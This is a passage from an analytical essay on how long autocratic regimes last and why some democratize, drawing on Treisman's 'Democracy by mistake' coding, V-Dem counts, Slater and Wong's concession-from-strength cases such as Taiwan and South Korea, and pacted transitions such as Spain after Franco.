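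Part of the link also comes from the definitions. One kind of non-coerced breakdown is the opposition winning a competitive election and taking office. Such a government nearly always meets the data set's test for democracy, at least at first, while one installed by a coup almost never does, because the officers took power without an election. Comparing forced exits with cases in which insiders had changed the rules but not yet held an election would better show whether peaceful exit helps democracy.

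Causation may also run the other way. A ruler who expects a democracy to succeed him has less to fear from leaving, so good prospects for democracy may make a peaceful exit more likely.

The figures are discouraging for opponents of a personalist ruler, whichever explanation is right. Unforced exits from such regimes have better results but are rare, and most democracies that followed personalist rule came after someone used force.

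### Whether regimes become harder to remove

Djuve and colleagues note that regimes are typically more fragile in their early years. One possible reason is entrenchment, in which what a regime builds makes it safer each year. The other is selection, in which weak regimes fall early, so the old ones are mostly those that were sturdy from the start.

If regimes entrench themselves, each year that opponents wait makes a regime harder to remove. If older regimes are less likely to fall only because the weaker ones fell early, a given regime is no harder to remove in its tenth year than in its first.

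Selection alone can greatly lower the average failure rate. Suppose 1,000 regimes begin in the same year. Half are fragile, with a 20% chance of failing each year, and half are sturdy, with a 2% chance. No regime becomes stronger or weaker over time.

| Years since founding | Fragile regimes left | Sturdy regimes left | Average failure rate in the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 11% |
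| 5 | 164 | 452 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 54 | 409 | 4.1% |
| 20 | 6 | 334 | 2.3% |

After ten years the average failure rate has fallen by more than half, only because most of the fragile regimes have gone. Suppose instead that all 1,000 regimes were identical, and that each became safer along the path in the last column. The expected number of failures in each year would be exactly the same as in the first case. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart from data on how long regimes last unless they also have information about the regimes themselves.

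This kind of selection always lowers the average risk of ending, so a falling average exaggerates any real strengthening. If the average risk in a mixed group of regimes stayed level as they aged, the individual regimes would be getting weaker.

Real regimes differ about as much as the ones in the example. If annual failure rates had stayed at 13% for military regimes and 2% for monarchies, 6% of the military regimes would have survived for 20 years, compared with 67% of the monarchies. A researcher who ignored regime type would see old autocracies failing less often and might conclude that age had strengthened them.

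Bienen and van de Walle (1989), in *Time and Power in Africa*, tried to account for such differences for individual rulers. They used life tables, which actuaries use to work out the chance of dying at each age, and statistical models that allow for several influences at once. The best predictor of whether an African leader would lose power in a given period was how long he had already ruled. The risk fell the longer he had held power, and the particular country or leader made little difference.

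This is evidence against the simplest kind of selection, in which recorded facts about leaders or countries explain who lasts, but it can't rule out selection by qualities that are hard to record. For example, a leader who is good at judging which officers to trust will tend to survive his first few years, and he will still be good at it in his twentieth. The study also concerns leaders, who may become more secure even if their regimes do not.

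Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, gives a reason to think that some leaders actually become harder to remove. A ruler who takes power from his allies until they can no longer threaten a coup has reduced his own risk of being overthrown. This would be true entrenchment, although selection would also play a part, because only rulers who survive the early struggle with their allies get that far.

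A leader who entrenches himself in this way may weaken his regime, because the party or officer corps he has broken up could have chosen a successor and continued without him. That would help explain why personalist regimes have tended to end much sooner than dominant-party ones, even though their rulers face fewer constraints.

### Regimes born in revolution

The most striking differences in how long regimes last go back to how they began. In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues studied all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 and found that those founded in violent social revolution were especially durable. The regimes in Russia, China, Cuba and Vietnam each lasted more than half a century. The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020) puts the average lifespan at nearly 40 years for revolutionary regimes and 15 for others.

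Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, report from the same research that 71% of revolutionary regimes survived for 30 years or more, compared with 19% of other authoritarian regimes. At constant failure rates, about 1.1% of revolutionary regimes and about 5.4% of the others would have failed each year, which agrees with their finding that revolutionary regimes failed at barely a fifth of the rate of other regimes.

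A difference this large would make revolutionary regimes much more common among old autocracies than among new ones. If one new regime in ten were revolutionary, then at these survival rates revolutionary regimes would make up about 29% of those surviving after 30 years and about 61% after 60. The world's oldest dictatorships would then be mostly regimes with an unusual history, and studying them would reveal little about how age affects an ordinary one.

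Lachapelle and colleagues' explanation does include a kind of entrenchment. They argue that revolutionary governments tend to face serious military threats in their early years, and that fighting these threats produces a united ruling party and a loyal security force, and destroys rival centers of power. So these regimes may have built their strength after taking power. But if they built most of it in the first few years, they did not gradually become entrenched over decades. Average failure rates can't show when the regimes grew stronger. To find out, researchers would need to compare young revolutionary regimes with old ones, and check whether the risk of failure leveled off after the early wars or kept falling long afterwards.

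Revolutionaries may also differ from other rulers before they take power. A movement that can win a violent revolution probably already has discipline, committed followers and experienced fighters, all of which would help it govern. Some of the apparent effect of revolution could therefore be another case of selection.

### Differences between countries and periods

Some countries have had far more regimes than others. Djuve and colleagues count 45 in Bolivia, 43 in Mexico and 41 in Peru, but only seven in Sweden and six each in Canada and Japan. These totals include democracies, and some countries' records go back further than others'. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that a regime's chances of surviving depend heavily on which country it is in.

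One way to deal with this is to compare each country with its own past, as Djuve and colleagues did for national income. When their model compared countries within the same region, regimes in richer countries were clearly less likely to break down. When it compared each country only with itself at other times, the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant. Part of the apparent benefit of wealth may therefore come from other lasting differences between rich and poor countries. Part of the apparent benefit of age could disappear in the same way. Djuve and colleagues accounted for a regime's age in these models to keep it from distorting their other results, but they were not trying to explain why young regimes are fragile.

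A regime's risk of breakdown also depends on the period. Djuve and colleagues used a statistical method to look for years when the overall frequency of breakdown changed, and found four (1798, 1881, 1913 and 1995). Breakdowns were frequent from 1798 to 1881 and again from 1913 to 1995, a period that included both world wars, decolonization and the Cold War. They were much less common from 1881 to 1913 and from 1995 until the data ended in 2016. About 20% of the world's regimes broke down in 1848, compared with between 1% and 5% a year in the decades from 1880 to the First World War.

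An autocracy founded in 1990 spent most of its first 25 years in a calm period, while one founded in 1910 went through a world war and the collapse of several empires. If the first lasted longer, the calmer period may be the reason. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing young and old regimes in the same year.

The frequency of different kinds of regime breakdown has also risen and fallen over time. Coups, whether by soldiers or civilians, have been the most common cause overall since 1789. They were especially frequent in the 1960s and 1970s and have since declined sharply. Popular uprisings peaked around 1848 and in the 1920s, and were nearly as common again by the 2010s. Liberalization guided by those in power was most frequent around the end of the Cold War, but it also peaked in the 1820s and 1860s. Djuve and colleagues warn that studies beginning in 1946 can mistake part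 of a cycle for a permanent trend, and the decline in coups since the 1970s may be an example.

The evidence for selection is therefore strong, because regimes differ greatly by type, origin and country, and the sturdier ones outlast the rest. The evidence for entrenchment is more limited, though entrenchment is plausible for individual rulers who have overpowered their allies and for regimes that survived a revolutionary war. An ordinary autocracy that has lasted 20 years is likely to last another year, but its survival is weak evidence that it was easier to remove 19 years ago.

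### Autocracies today

The most recent worldwide count comes from the University of Gothenburg's Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which combines the judgments of thousands of country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The previous year's figures were 91 and 88, according to Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels*.

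A change of one country is well within the margin of error. Nord and colleagues think that 13 of the countries they class as democracies could be autocracies and that eight of the autocracies could be democracies, so the true number of autocracies could be from 84 to 105. The longer trend is clearer. The number of democracies rose from 36 in 1975 to a peak of 95 in 2016, and has drifted down since. The number of autocracies was lowest in 2004, at 82.

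About 74% of the world's people, or six billion, now live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Of the 92 autocracies, 57 are what Nord and colleagues call electoral autocracies, including India, Russia and Turkey. They hold multiparty elections that are not free or fair enough to count as democratic. The other 35, including China and Saudi Arabia, are closed autocracies, which are more repressive. The number of closed autocracies has risen from 22 in 2019.

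V-Dem's count of 92 autocracies is not directly comparable with the 54 that Geddes and colleagues counted in 2010, because V-Dem includes smaller countries and has stricter criteria for democracy, including universal suffrage and reasonable freedom for the press and civic groups. V-Dem also counts countries rather than regimes, so its total can stay the same even when many autocratic regimes fall and other autocracies replace them.

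Nord and colleagues also report that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratize go on to become democracies. That figure leaves out every autocracy that never began, so it doesn't show that autocrats often give way. Few autocracies are beginning to democratize now. Only 18 countries are becoming more democratic, and some of these are already democracies, while 44 are becoming less so. In 2005, 27 countries were becoming more democratic and 12 less so.

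The Arab Spring is a small test of the older data. When Geddes and colleagues wrote, popular revolts had recently brought down the regimes of Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen, and only Tunisia had become a democracy. They estimated from breakdowns since 1990 that the chance of democracy was 67% after a dominant-party regime (as in Tunisia and Egypt) and 50% after a personalist one (as in Libya and Yemen), which implies two or three new democracies out of four. But they warned that this was too optimistic because of the force and bloodshed involved, and the usual rate for coerced breakdowns implies fewer than one. By the end of 2025 none of the four was a democracy, since Nord and colleagues class Israel as the only one in the Middle East and North Africa.

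## Whether democracies began by choice or by error

Counts of regime breakdowns show little about what the rulers intended, so Treisman studied the history of 270 democratizations between 1800 and 2015. He concluded that about three-quarters followed at least one mistake by people trying to keep power.

### How Treisman coded the cases

Scholars disagree about what counts as democratization, so Treisman used eight definitions. Some require a large move toward democracy on a scale such as Polity's, wherever the country ends up. Others require the country to cross a threshold, such as competitive elections in which at least half of men can vote, and the rest require both. Together, the eight definitions yielded 316 cases, but he dropped 46 in which he could find no democratic reform. Chile in 1909, for example, had qualified only because rising literacy pushed the share of men entitled to vote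 above half.

For each remaining case, Treisman wrote a summary of events, using more than 2,000 histories, newspapers, diplomatic cables, diaries and memoirs in all. He then judged whether the case fit any of five theories in which rulers choose democracy, and whether the rulers had made any of ten kinds of mistake. He graded each judgment on a five-point scale from "very probably no" to "very probably yes". His main figures count cases given either of the top two grades.

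Under Treisman's definition, a ruler normally makes a mistake if he chooses an action with a 10% chance of saving his regime over one with a 20% chance, even though the second would probably have failed too. The definition covers rulers who reasoned well from false information as well as those who reasoned badly. It excludes rulers who knowingly risked their power for something they valued more, such as avoiding bloodshed.

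These judgments placed each case on one of three paths. The ranges in the table show how the shares vary across the eight definitions.

| Path | Rule for including a case | Average share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Rulers announced reforms while still in office, and no probable mistake contributed | 23% | 14–31% |
| Unintended but unavoidable | Rulers lost power before any reform, and no probable mistake contributed | 3% | 1–6% |
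| By mistake | At least one probable mistake contributed | 74% | 67–85% |

Treisman's *Online Appendix to “Democracy by mistake”* (2020) discusses the example of Greece in 1974. Dimitrios Ioannidis, who led the military junta, supported a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island in response. Ioannidis ordered his commanders to attack Turkey, but they knew the army was unready and refused. Senior officers then brought back a civilian politician, Konstantinos Karamanlis, as prime minister.

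Treisman rejected all five theories of deliberate choice for Greece. The junta had no wish to liberalize, and the officers who removed Ioannidis wanted to avoid a war, so they were not offering democracy to persuade citizens to fight. He rated the Cyprus intervention and the order to attack as "very probable" mistakes. He rated the killing of at least 34 people when troops crushed a student protest in 1973 as only a "maybe", because its immediate effect was to bring a harsher leader to power. For each mistake, he also had to name a better option. He thinks Ioannidis could have improved the regime's chances by agreeing on a plan with his commanders.

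### What the rulers got wrong

Half of all the democratizations followed two or more mistakes, so the shares below add up to more than 74%.

| Kind of mistake | Average share of democratizations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security forces | 26% | Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay groomed a son whom his officers distrusted as his successor |
| Repression that backfires | 22% | Hussain Muhammad Ershad, Bangladesh, 1990 |
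| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% | Guatemala's government candidates received about 4,000 more votes than voters had cast in 1944 |
| Failed domestic policy | 18% | Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti televised his wife's lavish ball to a hungry country |
| Failed foreign policy | 17% | Leopoldo Galtieri, Argentina, 1982 |
| Dividing civilian supporters | 15% | Juan Perón of Argentina picked a fight with the Catholic Church |
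| Refusing useful concessions | 13% | Louis-Philippe, France, 1848 |
| Too little repression or surveillance | 12% | Some leaders went on vacation while unrest spread |
| Concessions that run out of control | 10% | Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet Union |
| Giving power to a secret reformer or a weak defender of the regime | 8% | Suharto of Indonesia chose B. J. Habibie, whose reforms undermined the ruling party |

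Louis-Philippe lost his throne after refusing a very small extension of the vote. As Treisman recounts in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, street protests began after the government banned an opposition banquet, and grew after troops shot dead several dozen people. Adolphe Thiers begged the king to accept a reform that would have raised the share of the population with the vote from about 0.5% to 0.8%. Even the banquet's organizers wanted only 1%. Louis-Philippe refused, fled to England in disguise, and was replaced by a provisional government that called an election with close to universal male suffrage. Treisman accepts that a compromise might not have saved him, but thinks an early one would have improved his odds.

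Gorbachev made the opposite error. His memoirs describe a plan for a humane socialism, with the Communist Party still in charge and the country's borders unchanged. But his reforms gave his opponents room to demand more, and by 1990 he was telling a journalist that he was "going around in circles". Members of the Politburo, the party's top committee, came to think they had made a mistake by choosing him as leader.

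Galtieri said in 1981 that earlier juntas were wrong to think elections would solve Argentina's political problem. The next year he invaded the Falkland Islands to distract the public from the economy and human rights abuses, and to restore the army's honor. He did not expect Britain to send a fleet, but it did, and Argentina surrendered within three months. The defeat set off violent protests, split the armed forces and forced Galtieri to resign. His successor, General Reynaldo Bignone, saw no option but to end military rule.

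Ershad's government tried to suppress its opponents by force. In 1990 the shooting of several students and a professor set off demonstrations across Bangladesh that led to his fall and his arrest for corruption. Violence like this can work, and Treisman counts it as a mistake only where it brought more people into opposition or drove away the regime's supporters.

In a 2017 version of the study, Treisman attributed such errors to overconfidence and the tendency to overestimate one's control over events. But even a clear-headed dictator has trouble getting accurate information. People who fear him hide their opinions from pollsters, and officers who seem loyal may desert him once they see others do so. Treisman is more puzzled that some autocrats last so long than that many eventually blunder.

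### Whether hindsight creates the mistakes

A coder who knows that a ruler fell could nearly always find an error to fit the case, because Treisman's list includes conceding too much and conceding too little, as well as repressing too hard and not hard enough. The same ruler can also make opposite errors at different times.

Treisman answers a version of this objection in Asterisk. Some of his colleagues think it is too easy to explain puzzling behavior as irrational. He replies that it is harder than explaining behavior as rational, because a researcher must work out the ruler's best course and then find evidence of what the ruler knew and believed. He also answers the complaint that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, saying that every causal claim involves a comparison with events that did not happen. He tried to consider only alternatives that required little change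 to earlier history, and rejected about 7% of possible mistakes because their alternatives required too much.

The reply is convincing where evidence from the time supports it. Thiers urged Louis-Philippe to compromise before anyone knew how the crisis would end, and before the Turkish invasion Ioannidis told an American diplomat that his own hasty decision "might have been stupid". The reply is less convincing for Galtieri. Treisman judges whether a choice was a mistake by the real odds when the ruler made it, and nobody can measure those odds for an event that happened only once. If there was only a one-in-three chance that Britain would fight, invading may have been a reasonable gamble for a junta already in trouble.

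Treisman also notes that hindsight makes events seem inevitable, which would lead historians to overlook mistakes. But hindsight also makes events seem predictable, so a ruler who failed to predict them looks careless. It is unclear which effect is larger. The share of cases with mistakes rises from 74% to 81% when only the best-documented cases are counted. This may be because thin records omit errors, or because longer records give a coder more decisions to criticize.

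Under a stricter standard that counts only "very probable" mistakes, the average across the eight definitions falls to about 54%, according to the figures in the appendix. That still exceeds the roughly 41% of cases that fit a theory of deliberate choice when every "maybe" counts in the theories' favor.

A research assistant independently coded 14 randomly selected cases from the same sources. Treisman had attributed 12 to mistakes, one to deliberate choice and one to unavoidable events. The assistant attributed the same 12 to mistakes but classed the other two as deliberate. A coder who attributed every case to mistakes would also have matched Treisman on 12, so it matters more that the assistant identified the same two exceptions. Because the sample is so small, the two coders could still disagree on nearly a fifth of the full list.

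Treisman and the assistant agreed much less about which mistakes the rulers had made. Treisman found a major domestic policy failure in two of the 14 cases, while the assistant found such failures in seven. Treisman takes this as a sign that he was cautious. It also suggests that the share of cases attributed to each kind of mistake depends heavily on who does the coding. And because both coders knew how each case ended, hindsight could have shaped the judgments they agreed on. A better test would give coders histories of both rulers who fell and rulers who survived, with each history stopping before the outcome.

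### What successful cases can show

Leaving out autocrats who kept power causes a second problem. Suppose 1,000 autocrats face serious unrest, 740 of them blunder, and 100 lose power to a democracy. Even if blunders made no difference, about 74 of those 100 would have blundered, which gives the same 74%. Some rulers do survive large errors. Saddam Hussein lost the Gulf War in 1991 and ruled Iraq for another 12 years.

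Treisman acknowledges this limit and makes no general causal claim. He judges, case by case, whether a better choice would have made democratization less likely. Those judgments may be right, but neither a dictator nor his opponents can use them to determine how dangerous a given mistake is.

Failed reforms are especially important for judging concessions like Gorbachev's. Boese and Eberhardt (2021) treat democratization as a two-stage process. An autocracy first liberalizes, which may take years or decades, and then either becomes a democracy or doesn't. They warn that ignoring countries that liberalized but never became democracies can bias estimates of democracy's economic effects. For the same reason, anyone who studies only the reforms that ended in democracy will overestimate how often rulers lose power after making concessions.

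Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, defend selecting only cases in which a regime changed, because they wanted to check whether the process a theory describes actually took place. This is a sound way to reject an explanation. If a theory holds that rulers extended the vote to prevent a revolution, and one country's rulers did no such thing, the theory fails for that country whatever happened elsewhere. Treisman's study is therefore better evidence against theories of deliberate choice than for the power of mistakes.

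### How often rulers chose democracy

The five theories that Treisman tested give rulers different reasons to share power. At least one fit the evidence in 29% of cases, on average:

- **Ending a deadlock (16%).** Rival groups agree on democratic rules after a long struggle that none can win, as Colombia's parties did between 1956 and 1958.
- **Preventing revolution (5%).** The vote serves as a promise of redistribution, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. South Africa in 1994 is the clearest case.
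- **Winning a war (5%).** Rulers need citizens to fight. Italy's prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, extended the vote in 1912 while conscripts were fighting in Libya.
- **Beating a rival party (5%).** Reformers expect the new voters to support them, as Gladstone's Liberals did in Britain.
- **Reducing patronage (2%).** Reformers want governments to spend money on public services rather than favors. The Ottoman reformer Midhat Pasha had this aim when he sought a constitution in the 1870s.

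The theory that rulers democratize to prevent revolution fits the evidence poorly, even though historical accounts mention popular mobilization before at least 75% of democratizations. In almost half of those cases, protesters overthrew the rulers, and the new government made the reforms. In more than a fifth, people were protesting about something other than redistribution, such as a lost war or a rigged election. Sometimes the rulers wanted less redistribution. Poland's Communists, for example, hoped that bringing the opposition into politics would win support for painful price reforms.

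Treisman reports a similar result from an unpublished 2012 paper by David Art, who examined 16 Western democratizations of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Art found clear evidence that fear of revolution prompted reform in only two, and ambiguous evidence in three more. Fear appears more important in statistical studies. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, whom Treisman also cites, found that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events anywhere on the continent. Both findings can be true if fear made reform more likely but wasn't the main motive in most countries. Fear may also have influenced rulers who never wrote about it.

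Haggard and Kaufman found much more evidence of pressure from below in the transitions of 1980 to 2000. They looked for disadvantaged groups whose demands threatened the rulers, and for signs that the rulers had compromised or left because repression was becoming harder to sustain. Depending on which list of transitions they used, 55% to 58% met both conditions. But they counted ambiguous cases such as Niger, where the protesters were mainly civil servants and students defending their own benefits, and foreign donors were also pressing the government. Without such cases, the share falls to about 30%.

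Even 30% is far above Treisman's 5%, largely because the two studies tested different things. Haggard and Kaufman included rulers who simply gave up, and they did not require evidence that democracy served as a promise of future redistribution. Haggard and Kaufman count Argentina in 1983 as a clear case of pressure from below, while Treisman counts it as the result of Galtieri's mistake. Both descriptions can be true, since the lost war helped bring protesters onto the streets.

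The two studies conflict more directly over rulers who opened politics without much pressure. Haggard and Kaufman found several who believed, rightly or wrongly, that they could control what followed. Turkey's generals allowed an election in 1983 after crushing radical groups, banning most new parties and reserving a veto over important policies. The one opposition party they had allowed to compete won, which surprised them. Treisman classes this as a concession that the rulers lost control of, and the former junta leader, Kenan Evren, later regretted not having created a party to represent the military. But the generals kept their veto, so they may have lost less than they would have by staying in office.

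Another explanation puts less weight on any ruler's decisions. Haggard and Kaufman (2016), in *Democratization During the Third Wave*, note that many military and one-party dictatorships lost foreign support when the Cold War wound down. More dictators probably fell around 1990 because foreign patrons stopped rescuing them from their mistakes, not because dictators had become much more foolish. Treisman largely accepts this kind of argument. He thinks that conditions such as economic development determine whether a country is ready for democracy, and that mistakes help determine when the change comes. His 74% therefore doesn't mean that mistakes were three-quarters of the cause.

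### When a choice follows a threat or a mistake

The 23% of cases that Treisman classes as deliberate include rulers who did not give up power freely. Only about a third of these cases fit one of the five theories. In the others, rulers acted for different reasons, including foreign occupation and international pressure. A king who accepts a constitution because he fears a mob also counts as having chosen it, provided he made no earlier mistake.

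Rulers who would probably have been safe without reform were much rarer. Only two of the five motives, beating a rival party and reducing patronage, don't require a threat or deadlock, and together they fit at most about 7% of cases. The true share could be higher, because rulers may also have been unthreatened in some of the deliberate cases that fit none of the five theories.

The 23%, however, leaves out many real decisions. In another 19% of cases, rulers made a choice that fits one of the theories, but only after a mistake. Pinochet, for example, negotiated protections for the army after losing his plebiscite. Treisman compares such a ruler to a chess player who resigns when he sees checkmate coming. If these cases count as choices, the total rises to 42%.

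### A rough yearly rate

These shares describe only countries that democratized. Combining them with the data on regime breakdown gives a rough idea of how often autocratic regimes choose democracy in a given year.

The 14-year median life in Geddes and colleagues' data implies that about 5% of regimes ended each year. A little under half of those breakdowns, say 45%, led to democracy, and about 23% of democratizations were deliberate:

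0.05 × 0.45 × 0.23 ≈ 0.005

By this estimate, about one in 200 autocratic regimes deliberately democratizes each year, and about one in ten would eventually end this way. The yearly rate depends considerably on how "choice" is defined.

| What counts as a choice | Share of democratizations | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reform to beat a rival party or reduce patronage | At most 7% | Under 0.2% |
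| Treisman's deliberate cases | 23% | 0.5% |
| Deliberate cases, plus choices that followed a mistake | 42% | 0.9% |

The calculation gives only an order of magnitude, because the datasets cover different cases. Geddes and colleagues' data begin in 1946, while Treisman's go back to the early nineteenth century, when deliberate reform was more common. Mistakes contributed to 59% of democratizations before 1927 but 79% of those since 1963, so at most about 21% of recent democratizations were deliberate.

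The events don't match either. Some of Treisman's democratizations were reforms that left the same group in power, which Geddes and colleagues would not record as a breakdown. He also counts some countries that opened up in stages more than once, such as Taiwan in 1986–87 and 1992.

Multiplying averages also assumes that short-lived and long-lived regimes are equally likely to choose democracy, which is probably false. Military regimes were short-lived and the most likely to give way to democracy, so they may have deliberately democratized at a rate well above half a percent, and monarchies and personalist regimes at a rate well below it.

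The chance that a ruler chooses reform also varies over a regime's life. Unrest came before most democratizations, so the chance in a given year is probably well above one in 200 for a ruler facing a large protest movement and lower than that for a ruler in a quiet year.

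## Regimes that negotiated their own exit

Few autocracies deliberately democratize in any one year, but a single clear case would refute the claim that autocrats never leave unless forced out. The best candidates are ruling parties that held fair elections because they expected to win, and rulers who negotiated the terms of their departure with their opponents. Most acted under some pressure, and several kept more power than they appeared to give up.

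### Conceding while still strong

In *Conceding and Thriving* (2012), the political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argue that democratization requires a military junta to withdraw from government, whereas a ruling party can hold a fair election and stay in power if it wins. Some of the strongest ruling parties may therefore have the least to fear from democratization.

In *The Strength to Concede* (2013), Slater and Wong describe when a party is most likely to take that risk. It needs large advantages over its rivals, such as branches across the country and a record of economic growth. It must also have suffered a setback showing that its power has peaked. And its leaders must decide that they need a new claim to rule, because growth and order no longer satisfy the public.

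The setback might be a poor result in an unfair election, mass protest, an economic crisis or the loss of a foreign patron's support. Slater and Wong use the term "bittersweet spot" for the period when more repression no longer seems likely to restore stability but the ruling party still seems to have a good chance of winning a fair election. A party at the height of its power sees no reason to change, and one that has declined too far expects to lose and perhaps to face revenge. Malaysia's ruling coalition refused to reform after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, grew weaker for two decades, and lost the 2018 election even though it still restricted its opponents.

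This explanation differs from Acemoglu and Robinson's, in which elites share power to avert a revolution. In *Democracy through Strength*, the opening chapter of their 2022 book *From Development to Democracy*, Slater and Wong argue that Asian rulers who expected defeat or disorder refused to reform, however much pressure they faced. But Slater and Wong also think an autocrat is extremely unlikely to accept democracy without some political challenge.

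Michael Miller, another political scientist, connects the two explanations. According to the podcast Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* (2022), he argues that democratization is most likely when it will shift power the least. The shift can be small because the rulers are already weak, or because they expect to be strong in a democracy.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Slater and Wong's clearest example is Taiwan. The Kuomintang (KMT) ruled mainland China until the Communists defeated it in 1949, and then governed Taiwan under martial law for 38 years. In 1979 the United States moved its embassy to Beijing, which made the KMT less sure of American protection. A clash over a pro-democracy rally that year, known as the Kaohsiung Incident, helped unify the opposition, according to a timeline from Queen's University. By the early 1980s the KMT was losing ground even in elections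 designed to favor it.

In 1986, opponents of Taiwan's ruling party, the KMT, founded the Democratic Progressive Party, although martial law banned new parties. President Chiang Ching-kuo tolerated it and lifted martial law the next year. He died in January 1988. Taiwan held free elections in 1991 and 1992 and its first direct presidential election in 1996, as the Taipei Times (2012) recounts. The KMT won all three. It held the presidency until 2000 and regained it in 2008.

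Of these cases, Taiwan comes closest to reform by a regime that was not under threat. The KMT still controlled the army and the police, and no uprising was about to overthrow it. But it did face some pressure, because it depended on the United States for its defense against China, and a more democratic Taiwan had a better claim to American support.

Treisman nevertheless uses Taiwan to illustrate how insiders can promote a leader who undermines their system. Chiang's successor, Lee Teng-hui, took reform so far that furious party veterans expelled him after he left office. Treisman's account is more compatible with Slater and Wong's than it seems. He doesn't count democratization as a mistake when rulers choose it expecting to dominate afterwards, and the KMT did dominate for more than a decade. The veterans who wanted to keep the old system had misjudged Lee, even though their party benefited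 from his reforms.

South Korea's rulers faced much more immediate danger. In June 1987 huge crowds demonstrated against the government of Chun Doo-hwan, a general who had taken power in a coup. The protesters came from many social classes, the United States was pressing for reform, and Seoul was due to host the Olympics the following year. On June 29 Roh Tae-woo, a former general and Chun's chosen successor, accepted the protesters' demand for a direct presidential election.

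Roh had reason to think he could win it. *The Strength to Concede in Developmental Asia*, Denney's (2013) review of Slater and Wong's work, points to the regime's economic record, a middle class whose economic interests matched the party's, and a divided opposition. The two main opposition leaders, Kim Young-sam and Kim Dae-jung, both ran in December and split about 55% of the vote. Roh won with about 37%. Conservatives and their allies, who came to include Kim Young-sam, kept the presidency until Kim Dae-jung won it in 1997.

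Denney also describes Wong's argument that the concession weakened the opposition. Hostility to dictatorship had held the protest movement together, and once Roh agreed to a fair election, the protesters had much less in common.

Slater and Wong contrast Roh with Ferdinand Marcos, whom protesters drove from the Philippines in February 1986. The Philippine army was too divided to defend Marcos, and his American backers had abandoned him. Roh still had a united army and party behind him, so he could have chosen repression. On this view, South Korea shows that a regime can concede well before it nears collapse.

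But the crowds make it hard to argue that he chose without being under threat. Treisman thinks South Korea probably fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of reform to prevent a revolution. The two accounts differ on how close the regime was to being overthrown, and Roh's election victory doesn't show which is right. South Korea's reform is best classed as a concession under threat, made by a ruler who expected to keep power and did.

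### Why China's rulers refused in 1989

China's Communist Party faced mass protests in 1989 and sent in the army, which killed hundreds of people, if not more, in Beijing. Slater and Wong argue that the party was too weak to risk democratic reform. The Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society, had badly damaged the party and the civil service, and the economic recovery was still recent. The party was strong enough to avoid collapse, but had little reason to expect that it would win a fair election or that the country would remain stable.

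The Chinese Communist Party also knew less about its public support than the KMT, which could estimate its own from the elections it already held. Without such elections, the Chinese party's leaders would have been guessing.

Slater and Wong think that the party has since become strong enough to concede, but has not received clear enough signals that it should. In *Whither China?*, a largely admiring review of their book, O'Brien (2024) finds it hard to say what would disprove this. The party's strength would explain why China democratized if it did, and if it didn't, the signals might have been too faint or its leaders might have refused. O'Brien adds that rulers may not feel as strong as they look. Many of the local Chinese officials he has interviewed seemed to be just trying to keep anything too bad from happening that day.

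Singapore offers a partial test. Slater and Wong wrote in 2012 that its ruling party was in the ideal position to concede after mild election losses the year before, though they wondered whether such mild losses would prompt reform. Ten years later, their book still listed Singapore as a country that could democratize from strength but had not.

The full set of twelve cases shows how little strength alone explains.

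| Strength of the regime | Conceded at some point | Did not concede |
|---|---|---|
| High | Japan, Taiwan, South Korea | Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong |
| Intermediate | Indonesia, Thailand, Myanmar | China, Vietnam, Cambodia |

Half of the stronger regimes conceded, and so did half of the weaker ones. Slater and Wong accept that strength makes this kind of democratization possible but doesn't determine which regimes attempt it. They think the difference comes from how each group of countries developed. For example, all three countries in the group they call "developmental Britannia" (Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong) refused, as did all three in their "developmental socialism" group (China, Vietnam and Cambodia). But each group has only three members, and Slater and Wong knew the outcomes when they formed the groups, so the pattern needs testing on other regions.

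Comparing cases in this way works well for learning how concessions happen. It can show that a party lost votes, that its leaders still expected to win, and that they then changed the rules. But it can't reliably show how often regimes concede, and Slater and Wong themselves say that most strong regimes probably refuse. Counting countries also hides how long the regimes that conceded took to do it. The KMT appears in the table as a party that conceded, but it had refused for nearly four decades.

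Some of the six concessions are also doubtful examples of voluntary exit. Japan democratized under American occupation. Economic collapse and riots drove Indonesia's Suharto from office in 1998, before his successor, B. J. Habibie, called free elections. The armies of Thailand and Myanmar later took power back.

### Bargains between moderates

Many rulers who couldn't expect to win elections have still negotiated their exit from power. In *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter explain this by dividing both the regime and the opposition into two groups. Within the regime, hardliners want to preserve it regardless of the consequences, while softliners think it can't last without some form of public consent. Within the opposition, radicals want to remove the old elite, while moderates will accept limits on what a new government can do to that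 elite.

The softliners and the moderates can then make a deal. The softliners hold free elections and restrain the hardliners. In return, the moderates calm street protests and promise not to seize property, purge the army or put officials on trial. The extremists on each side unintentionally make the deal easier to reach. Softliners can warn their colleagues that refusing to compromise will strengthen the radicals, and moderates can warn their followers that demanding too much will provoke a coup.

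O'Donnell and Schmitter thought every transition begins with important divisions inside the regime. Slater and Wong doubt this, because a confident party can decide to democratize while still united. In about 16% of the democratizations Treisman lists, a compromise ended a deadlock. Such bargains are therefore fairly common among successful transitions, but his list leaves out regimes in which the hardliners won the argument.

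**Spain after Franco.** Francisco Franco tried to make his dictatorship outlive him by filling state bodies with hardliners and naming Prince Juan Carlos as his successor. He said everything was "tied up, and well tied". After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos became king and set out to save the monarchy, which he thought would need modern political institutions. He appointed Adolfo Suárez as prime minister. Suárez was a career official of the regime, and Franco had considered his ambition dangerous.

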